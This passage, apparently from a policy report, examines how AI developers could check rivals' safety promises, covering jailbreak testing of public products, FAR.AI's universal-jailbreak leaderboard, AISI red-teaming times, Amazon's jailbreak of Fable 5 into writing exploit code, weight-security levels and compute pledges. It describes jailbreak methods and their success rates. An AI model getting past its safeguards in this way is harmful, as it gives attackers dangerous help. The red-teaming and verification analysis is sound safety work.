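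A voluntary body would also see only the models that companies chose to submit. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to give AISI its latest model. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. The refusals were not permanent, since AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its November release, but they show that the developer could decide each time whether to submit a model.

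Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks outside the company and a duty to fix the problems. Rivals would especially need the reporting, because they would learn nothing from a failed test if only the developer were told about it.

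## Misuse safeguards: testing a rival's public products

Safeguards against misuse have to stop a developer's customers from doing harm, so a rival can test some of them directly by becoming a customer. It can open an account, ask for help with something dangerous and see how the product responds. OpenAI would need this kind of evidence to use the clause in its Preparedness Framework about rivals with weaker safeguards. Such a test can show convincingly that a product's safeguards are weak, but it can rarely show that they are strong.

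### What a customer meets

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, which are smaller AI systems that read questions and answers and block harmful ones. They also check who is asking for sensitive abilities and search records of past use for signs of misuse. Anthropic uses all of these safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which is available to the public. A few trusted organisations can use the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

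| Safeguard | What a customer can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines to answer | How the model would behave without this training |
| Filters | A blocked request, sometimes with a notice | How strict the filter is for other customers |
| Account checks | The checks on the customer's own account | Who else has passed, and what they can do |
| Monitoring and bans | A warning or ban, if one comes | What staff look for and how quickly they act |

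A tester has to record which safeguard acted. When the filters block a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a careless tester could blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's answer.

How a rival should interpret an answer also depends on what the developer meant to block. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from helping with ransomware and other plainly criminal work, and with risky tasks that security professionals do, such as developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). It means to allow debugging and other benign work. Low-risk tasks, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, fall in between. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. So if Fable 5 answers one, that doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise. Another developer might block different tasks,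 so a rival that put the same questions to both products would partly be measuring a difference in policy. An agreement would need its own list of what every signatory must block.

### Rates of failure and refusal

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Cisco, the network equipment company, measured this for 15 closed models. The rate ranged from 2% to 65% when the attacker made a single request, and from 8% to 88% when the attacker persisted over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly equal on single requests, at 2.2% and 2.7%, but persistence raised their rates to 11% and 25%. A promise to keep the rate below 5% would therefore mean little unless it specified how hard the tester may try.

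A product that refused everything would score perfectly, so a tester should also count refusals of harmless requests. If a product refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless questions, its true refusal rate is probably between 2.1% and 4.3%. These tests are cheap, are unlikely to get anyone banned, and can reveal changes early. If a product starts answering borderline questions it used to refuse, the developer has either loosened its filters or made them more accurate, and a rival has good reason to run a harder test.

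Suppose a rival makes 300 harmful requests and the product refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the rival can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. With no failures, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests.

A failure rate at this 1% bound would still give someone who tries 100 times a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. The rival's 300 requests may also not be independent. If they are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the product treats all rewordings of a question alike, the rival has in effect made only ten tries, and the bound rises to 26%. Most importantly, the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. A determined attacker studies each refusal and changes the next request in response,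 and the rival cannot measure how often that would succeed by sending randomly chosen requests, however many it sends.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that happens to work on a single request.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' leading products. The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from mostly public ideas. A computer put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers tested them on requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They first tried each candidate on eight requests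 in a field, and only those that worked on at least half went on to larger sets. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on 75% or more of the 72 requests in any one field.

| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
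| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures are useful mainly for ranking the products. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on how cost is defined. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. The full report also has a stricter calculation, which allows for near-duplicates and the expense of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and gives $206. Timm and colleagues got the same ranking however they calculated cost.

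An automatic grader decided which answers were harmful. Staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% bar, so the counts are probably too low. But grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the companies, because staff found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 checked answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

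The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence than the high counts for the other two. Finding no working jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates implies that fewer than about 0.3% of candidates would work. But FAR.AI's components can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a product's responses, which they expect to be more effective against the best-protected products. They did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so the test measures whether a product gives detailed help more than how much harm that help could do.

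FAR.AI also proposes, as a minimal standard, that a product should withstand this set of known attacks by using defences other developers already use. Rivals could write this standard into an agreement and check it fairly easily, because FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to other frontier developers on request. A failure would be clear evidence of a breach, though passing would show only that the product met the minimum.

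### How long an expert needs

Finding no jailbreaks in a product can be weak evidence that none exist, as tests of GPT-5.6 show. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI then found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true because OpenAI had fixed the reported problems by then and AISI's testers could adapt their methods to the product. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks.

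UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, so the existence of one hardly distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one. The time an expert needs to find one is more informative. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI tester said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The tester added that companies had concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, so a model could resist those and still be easy to jailbreak for others. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported.

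Luck has a large effect on how long an expert takes to succeed. Suppose an expert has the same chance of succeeding in every hour of work. A single success after six hours is then compatible with a true average of 1.6 to 237 hours. If two products were equally strong, one would still take at least ten times as long as the other in 18% of comparisons, and at least 40 times as long in 5%. A 40-fold gap between two single measurements is therefore probably real, but a tenfold gap might be due to luck. A rival could reduce the error by having several experts work separately on each product, but they would need similar skill and similar knowledge of how the safeguards work.

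Developers also invite outsiders to attack their products, often for a reward. In a programme that Anthropic described in early 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a model protected by prototype filters to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. Anthropic says a later programme for Fable 5 took more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak.

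Rivals should interpret these hours with caution. The formula for zero failures does not apply, since the hours are not independent tries and the 183 people may all have had the same few ideas. The developer also chooses the questions, the rules and what to publish. To rely on such a programme, a rival would need to know how skilled the participants were and which version of the product they attacked.

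### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models, got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return from 1 July.

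Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that it was dangerous. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had got past the safety margin without reaching the abilities the filters were meant to restrict. Anthropic is an interested party, but others could check its central claim by giving the same tasks to the other models. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also disputed a public jailbreak claim made shortly after the launch.

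A rival that finds a jailbreak should therefore check whether other tools can do what the jailbroken model does before treating the finding as a breach. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for this purpose and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have scored high in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

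A shared scale would help rivals avoid false alarms, since an agreement could require a response only above a set level. But someone has to assign the scores, and a developer has an interest in low scores for its own product. Comparing the finding with other tools also takes time. In June the government acted within days of the launch, well before Anthropic published its comparison.

By the end of June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The filter improved safety, but it also meant that nobody could reproduce Amazon's result on the public product. A rival that wants to prove a breach has to save dated records and let a third party confirm the result before the developer changes the product. The rival should still report a dangerous flaw promptly, so the third party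 would have to work fast.

### Terms of service and Anthropic's 2025 withdrawal of access

A rival can test a product only as long as the developer lets it remain a customer. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The two companies published tests of each other's models that same month. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbade customers to reverse engineer Claude or use it to "build a competing product or service". OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry.

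The Decoder reported that OpenAI had systematically compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception covers much of what a rival needs to check safeguards, but Anthropic decides what counts as a safety evaluation. That is hard to decide, because a company can use the results of testing a competitor's model on questions about self-harm to check a promise or to improve its own product. Anthropic had also cut off the coding company Windsurf earlier that year after rumours that OpenAI might buy it.

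The developer's monitoring system may mistakenly flag even a permitted tester as a criminal. If each harmful request carried a 1% risk of suspension, an account would have a 5% chance of lasting through the 300 requests in the earlier calculation. A suspension is some evidence that the monitoring works, but it ends the test. The tester could continue under other names, but that might break the terms and would weaken its claim to have acted in good faith.

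### Different protection for different customers

A tester may also be measuring a product that other customers do not get. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it said it had trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of questions about weapons is likely to be flagged. The tester would then face stricter safeguards than an attacker with a new account would, and might wrongly conclude that the attacker would fail too.

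Ordinary settings can have a similar effect. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of persistent attacks by about 45 percentage points. If a developer changed that setting, the product could become much safer or more dangerous under the same name, so a rival would have to keep repeating its tests.

Developers may treat a tester they know very differently from a stranger. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of the usual protections, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections and enforcement during the tests so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately. This access helps a tester find weaknesses, so AISI may need less time than an attacker who has to guess how the safeguards work. A developer that recognised a rival's account could instead apply stricter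 filters to that account alone.

Known and unknown testers could check each other's results. An agreement might let a third party test through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify, alongside a recognised team with deeper access. If the safeguards appeared much stronger in the recognised team's tests than in the anonymous ones, the developer would have to explain why. The difference might have an innocent cause, such as a safeguard that reacts to an account's history.

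### Legal protection for good-faith testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes protections for outside testers, including a legal commitment by a company not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the tests as authorised under the main US law against hacking, make no claim under the copyright law that restricts breaking technical protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid them. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research had been done in good faith.

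Under a second commitment, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate those who had been doing good-faith research. This would matter at least as much to a rival as protection from lawsuits, because a suspension can stop a test at once. But if an appeal took weeks, the rival could not check anything in the meantime.

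The proposal would need some changes to work between competitors. The company being tested writes the rules and could write them narrowly. It might also argue that a rival with a commercial interest cannot be acting in good faith. To address this, each signatory could name a small testing team, keep it apart from product staff, and agree that it may use the results only to check safeguards. Outsiders such as FAR.AI are less open to this objection because they sell no competing model. Researchers can also report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but rivals would learn of a flaw only if Anthropic or the researcher told them.

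### Safeguards that no customer can test

A rival can check little of the monitoring a developer does behind the scenes. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords, and that it had prepared several ways to respond quickly. A rival with an account can't tell whether anybody does this work well. If it sends dangerous requests and nothing happens, the developer may have missed them, may be watching the account to learn more, or may have recognised the tester.

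Product tests also miss the access that some customers get under looser limits. Anthropic lets some users work without its filters after checking by hand that their organisation is legitimate and keeps its information secure. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. Both arrangements are useful because people who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work, but much of the protection then depends on how well the developer vets these customers. A developer could keep excellent filters on its public product while giving unfiltered access to partners with poor security, and no test of the public product would reveal it. To check this, someone would have to see the list of trusted customers and a sample of the decisions to admit them.

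A customer also cannot test the helpful-only models that a company's own researchers use. Filters, account checks and bans do not stop someone who has stolen the weights and runs the model elsewhere, and a customer cannot test how well a company guards against such theft.

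## Weight security, safety staffing and research agendas

An agreement may require each developer to guard its weights against theft, devote a minimum effort to safety research, or avoid certain lines of research. These promises leave very little public evidence, because a company can keep or break them without changing anything its customers, neighbours or investors see.

### Security levels for model weights

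A thief who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of building it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens produced. Rivals therefore have a stake in each other's security. A pause agreed by two companies achieves little if a third party steals a model from one of them and continues developing it. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include measures to protect weights.

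To make such measures comparable, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
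| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Four independent layers of security, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers, weights on an isolated network except when serving users |

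In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for it.

RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two inspectors could therefore agree on exactly which security measures a company has in place and still assign it different levels.

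Inspectors would also have to search widely. RAND describes 38 ways to steal weights, and strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. A thief needs to find only one forgotten copy. In *Security*, a talk on data centres published by FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

### Why silence is weak evidence against theft

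A company that reports no thefts of its model weights may have excellent security, or it may have failed to notice a theft. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about never became public. RAND also counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The public learned of those leaks, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, because copies of the weights spread online, which a spy agency would take care to avoid.

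Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody stole a developer's weights last year. If the developer would notice 30% of thefts and disclose half of those, 85% of thefts would go unannounced. A year without an announcement then lowers the rival's estimate only from 20% to 17.5%.

Ranking companies by reported break-ins can put them in the wrong order. If one company suffers ten break-ins and reports the eight it notices, while another suffers twenty and reports the two it notices, the second looks four times safer.

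More disclosure would help rivals, but it would also help attackers. For this reason, Anthropic gave only an outline of its planned security controls in October 2024. One control was to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. Thieves gain little from knowing that such traps exist, but a list of the fake files would make the traps useless. A rival that asks for the details may itself be a suspect, since Anthropic lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers its standard has to stop.

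### The scoring of the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments and found less public evidence about weight security than about any other commitment. The average score for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scoring used three yes-or-no indicators: whether a company had documented its protection of the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, which can't be right given its scores for individual companies.

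These scores measure published evidence of security, so a company could get full marks for describing good controls that it neglected. Some zeros had little to do with secrecy or neglect, because Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time and several other signatories barely developed models.

At least one company had published evidence for each indicator, so Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could probably disclose more without harm. Rivals would then know more about what a company claims to do, but they would still have no way to check it.

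### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

A written standard gives outsiders something firmer to check, but the company can change it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard applies to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons, such as biological weapons. It requires strong protection against weight theft by most attackers, including criminals and employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

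Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses do not warrant protection against such insiders. Outsiders could not judge how minor it was, because they did not know how many employees could request access. An exemption for 20 people would be small, but if it applied to most of the research staff, the standard would no longer cover theft by the people best placed to commit it. The exemption may also weaken protection against outside attackers because, as RAND points out, they can get in by posing as insiders.

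The timing has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have decided that the old wording demanded more than the risk justified, or found that it could not meet that wording before the launch. Rivals could use Anthropic's public log of policy changes to compare the two versions and date the change to the day, but they could not find out which explanation was true.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* tries to show, without secret information, that Anthropic is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Model weights are at most as safe as the data centres that hold them, so to comply, Anthropic would have to withstand corporate spies at the companies that host its models. The essay considers this unlikely. The argument depends on how one reads the policy, because the security standard does not cover cloud provider employees if they count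 as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's deputy security chief responded with a note, but the essay's author was unsure what to make of it.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends security roughly at SL4, but as an industry-wide goal that Anthropic will not commit to alone. Some further commitments apply if Anthropic can be confident that other developers are meeting the same recommendations. To apply these commitments to security, Anthropic would need evidence about its rivals' security of a kind that outsiders currently lack about its own.

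### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

Promises about safety budgets can also go unmet without outsiders noticing. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this over the next four years.

In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The public learned of the apparent failure ten months after the pledge, and only because insiders spoke. A rival that had counted the team's members and papers in the meantime would have seen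 a prominent group publishing respected research, but not the apparent shortfall in compute.

Even with access to OpenAI's records, a rival might have struggled to prove a breach, because the pledge did not explain how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its capacity then quadrupled each year, roughly its later growth rate. The table shows how much compute OpenAI would have had to give the team under three readings of the pledge.

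| Reading of the pledge | Owed at the start | Owed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 units | 20 units |
| 20% of one year's July 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5 units | 5 units |
| 20% of current capacity | 20 units | 320 units |

After two years, the most generous reading would give the team 64 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" seem to rule out the most generous reading, although a casual reader could easily understand the pledge that way. Under the first reading, the team's share of OpenAI's compute would have fallen to 1.25% by then without OpenAI breaking the pledge. OpenAI could also have said that it planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years, which run until July 2027.

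### What counts as safety work

A clearer formula would still leave open what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do things nobody wants, and it also makes a better product. A test of hacking ability can warn of danger or show engineers which skills to improve. Consider an invented developer with 1,000 technical staff:

| What counts as safety work | Staff | Share |
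|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and on how models work inside | 90 | 9% |
| Also misuse filters and tests for dangerous abilities | 200 | 20% |
| Also security and training models to follow instructions | 400 | 40% |

The developer could honestly report any of these counts. If an agreement required 20%, the developer could be far below the minimum, exactly at it or far above it, depending on which count it used, without reassigning anyone.

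Published staffing figures are also hard for rivals to check. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to do "security and security-adjacent work", but the company would decide whose work counts as security-adjacent.

Wang and colleagues had to supply their own definition when they scored a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. A company passed if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and the start-up Inflection passed, even though Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the scoring period ended. OpenAI failed, despite having the highest overall score. Across all indicators, the two people who scored each company initially disagreed in about a quarter of cases, partly because the commitments were vague.

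An agreement could reduce the problem by listing the kinds of work that count as safety work and requiring every signatory to report each separately. Rivals could then apply their own definitions to the same figures. They would still have to trust each company's account of how its staff spend their time, and many researchers work on both safety and products.

### Job listings, papers and staff profiles

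Job listings can reveal a new team or a change of priorities, sometimes months before the team produces anything. They do not show how many people the company hired, since one listing can lead to ten hires or none. Papers show that certain people did certain work, usually some time before publication. A company that publishes fewer papers may have cut its research or become more secretive.

Profiles on professional networking sites come closest to a headcount. Suppose a rival finds profiles for 150 people with safety-related job titles at a company. If 60–90% of the company's safety staff have such profiles, and 10–30% of the people found do other work, the true number is between about 117 and 225. That range is too wide for the rival to tell whether the company has kept a promise to employ 200.

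Changes are easier to detect than totals, because many of the errors stay roughly the same from month to month. If the number of profiles fell from 150 to 60 within a quarter, something probably changed at the company, though it may only have been the job titles. Outsiders are therefore more likely to notice that a safety team has collapsed than that it was always too small.

Headcount is also becoming a worse proxy for effort. OpenAI's team had well-known researchers, but they said they had too few chips. As AI models do more of the research, 20 people with plenty of compute may achieve more than 200 without it. Staff profiles don't show how much compute each person can use.

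### Research that a company promises not to do

Developers could agree not to pursue a dangerous method, such as training models to reason in a form people cannot read. They could also agree not to use a discovery, such as one that makes training much cheaper. Rivals have even less to observe with these commitments than with staffing.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that research discoveries are hard to protect from theft because they may exist in code, documents, experiments and people's heads at once. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The same features make it hard to check a company's promise not to use a discovery. The company can try a forbidden idea without a new building, and a small experiment looks much like the thousands of permitted ones run on the same chips.

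The first solid evidence of a developer's research agenda is usually a finished model, which may come late. In November 2023, journalists reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people regard as a precursor to the company's reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of those models, o1, ten months later. Without the leak, rivals would have had little evidence of the work until then.

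Rivals may also be unable to tell from a released model whether the company used a forbidden method. If such a method cut the compute needed for training by 30%, they could not detect the saving, because outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A rival might recognise a distinctive new ability but still not know which method produced it, since the company could have reached the same ability in a permitted way.

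Another problem with a promise not to use a discovery is that researchers cannot forget what they know. Once they know that an approach works, they can look for a permitted method that uses the same principle and skip ideas that the discovery has ruled out. The company would then benefit from the discovery while keeping its promise, at least literally.

Good security can make these promises harder to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies share each discovery only with the people who need it, which also reduces the number who could report a breach. If everyone who knew of a forbidden project had an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, a project known to 60 people would have a 95% chance of being reported in that time, compared with 26% for a project known to six.

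The company's own records might help. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work centrally and have AI systems search the logs for problems. If the logs were complete, a reviewer with access to them could search for a forbidden method. But Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

Rivals can check a promise to do research more easily than a promise to avoid it, because a company can publish its results, as AI Futures Project proposes for safety research. Rivals could judge the quality of the published work, but they would not know what the company had held back.

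### Certificates, tests, insurance and sworn statements

Rivals who cannot observe any of this directly might rely on somebody who has seen more, or on a penalty for lying.

Certificates are the most familiar substitute. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, and ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists both among the guidance it draws on. A rival can usually confirm that a certificate exists, but the detailed report normally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

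Audits can also miss violations because auditors check only samples. If 1% of the times staff open the weights bypass the required approval, an auditor who examines 60 at random has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong. An audit also shows little if its standard is easy to meet. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, because it designed that framework to be easy to meet. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's voluntary policy covers procedures, not outcomes.

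Penetration tests, in which a company pays outsiders to break in, provide more direct evidence. For SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded elite team with access to the company's designs and code and permission to test what a malicious insider could do. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but testers can miss others. Suppose a system has five serious weaknesses and the testers have a 70% chance of finding each. They will almost certainly find at least one, but they have an 83% chance of missing at least one, and a thief may need only one. A state may also have methods that the testers lack. Rivals would learn most if the company published the date and scope of the test and had the testers confirm that it had fixed the weaknesses they found.

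Incident reports depend on the company's ability to notice a problem and its willingness to admit it. In 2024 Anthropic reported several failures to follow its own safety policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. These admissions are mildly encouraging, since nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. But the company judged that all these failures posed minimal risk, so reporting them is only weak evidence that it would admit a serious one.

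Insurers have a financial reason to ask hard questions before they cover a company against theft, but they often rely on the applicant's answers, and their terms are usually private. They also have few past thefts of weights on which to base a price. A policy might cover only the developer's own losses, not the harm a stolen model does to everyone else, and the insurer would then have no reason to demand enough security to prevent that harm. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has also required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies.

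Sworn statements by executives make lying riskier, though they give rivals nothing new to observe. American law requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. Similar statements could cover safety budgets and research if a law penalized false ones.

Sworn statements would work best for facts that executives know. A chief executive can find out how much compute the safety team received and whether the company approved a forbidden project, so a false statement about either would be hard to excuse. But an executive can swear in good faith that nobody has stolen the weights and be wrong. The statement would also have to be specific, such as "the alignment team used at least 10% of our research compute in the third quarter", because a vague claim like "We devote adequate resources to safety" is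 almost impossible to prove false.

### Whether such promises belong in an agreement

Supporters can argue that a promise has effects even if rivals cannot check it. Employees can cite it when managers want to cut a safety budget, and a court or regulator may be able to enforce it if the facts emerge later. SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. Anthropic says its public goals are meant to force work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. OpenAI's pledge arguably had some effect of this kind, because it made the team's shortage of chips a broken promise rather than an internal quarrel.

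Critics can reply that these promises favour companies that sign and then ignore them. RAND expects SL4 to require significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience. A company that ignored its promise would avoid those sacrifices and get the same good publicity as one that kept it. Legal liability may also lead companies to promise less, as Gallagher thinks happened when Anthropic wrote a thinner framework for SB 53. Strict promises can distort judgement too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its binding thresholds had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

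Under the compliance condition, a developer whose rivals will never notice a breach keeps its promise only if it has some reason other than fear of their response. Developers often have such a reason to secure their weights, which are valuable property. The weights' value probably justifies good protection against criminals and competitors, but it may not justify the cost of stopping a determined state. Developers have a weaker commercial reason to fund safety research that does not improve their products, and a still weaker one to leave a profitable discovery unused.

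Such promises therefore seem worth including if the other side gives up nothing for them, but they are a poor exchange for a concession that rivals can see. If a developer limits its data centres in return for a competitor's promise to spend more on safety, the competitor can see the limit, but the developer may get nothing for it.

More specific wording can make some of these promises easier to check. Instead of promising SL4 security, a developer could promise to have a named outside firm try to steal its weights every year, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. It would also promise to let the firm announce when it finished and whether it succeeded. Rivals could then check that the test took place, but they would still have to decide how much they could infer from a failed attempt about what a state could do.

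## Embedded evaluators and auditors: what reaches a rival

A company can break many of its promises without leaving evidence that outsiders can see, but its records and its employees' memories usually hold some. An outside evaluator embedded in the company can read the records and question the employees. A rival learns only what the evaluator finds and is free to publish, so it has to judge the evaluator as well as the company.

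### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

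Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. So the evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can make METR remove non-public information. METR may then disclose that Anthropic has used this right, and whether any finding depends heavily on the missing information. METR can therefore announce an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic can prevent it from showing how it reached that conclusion.

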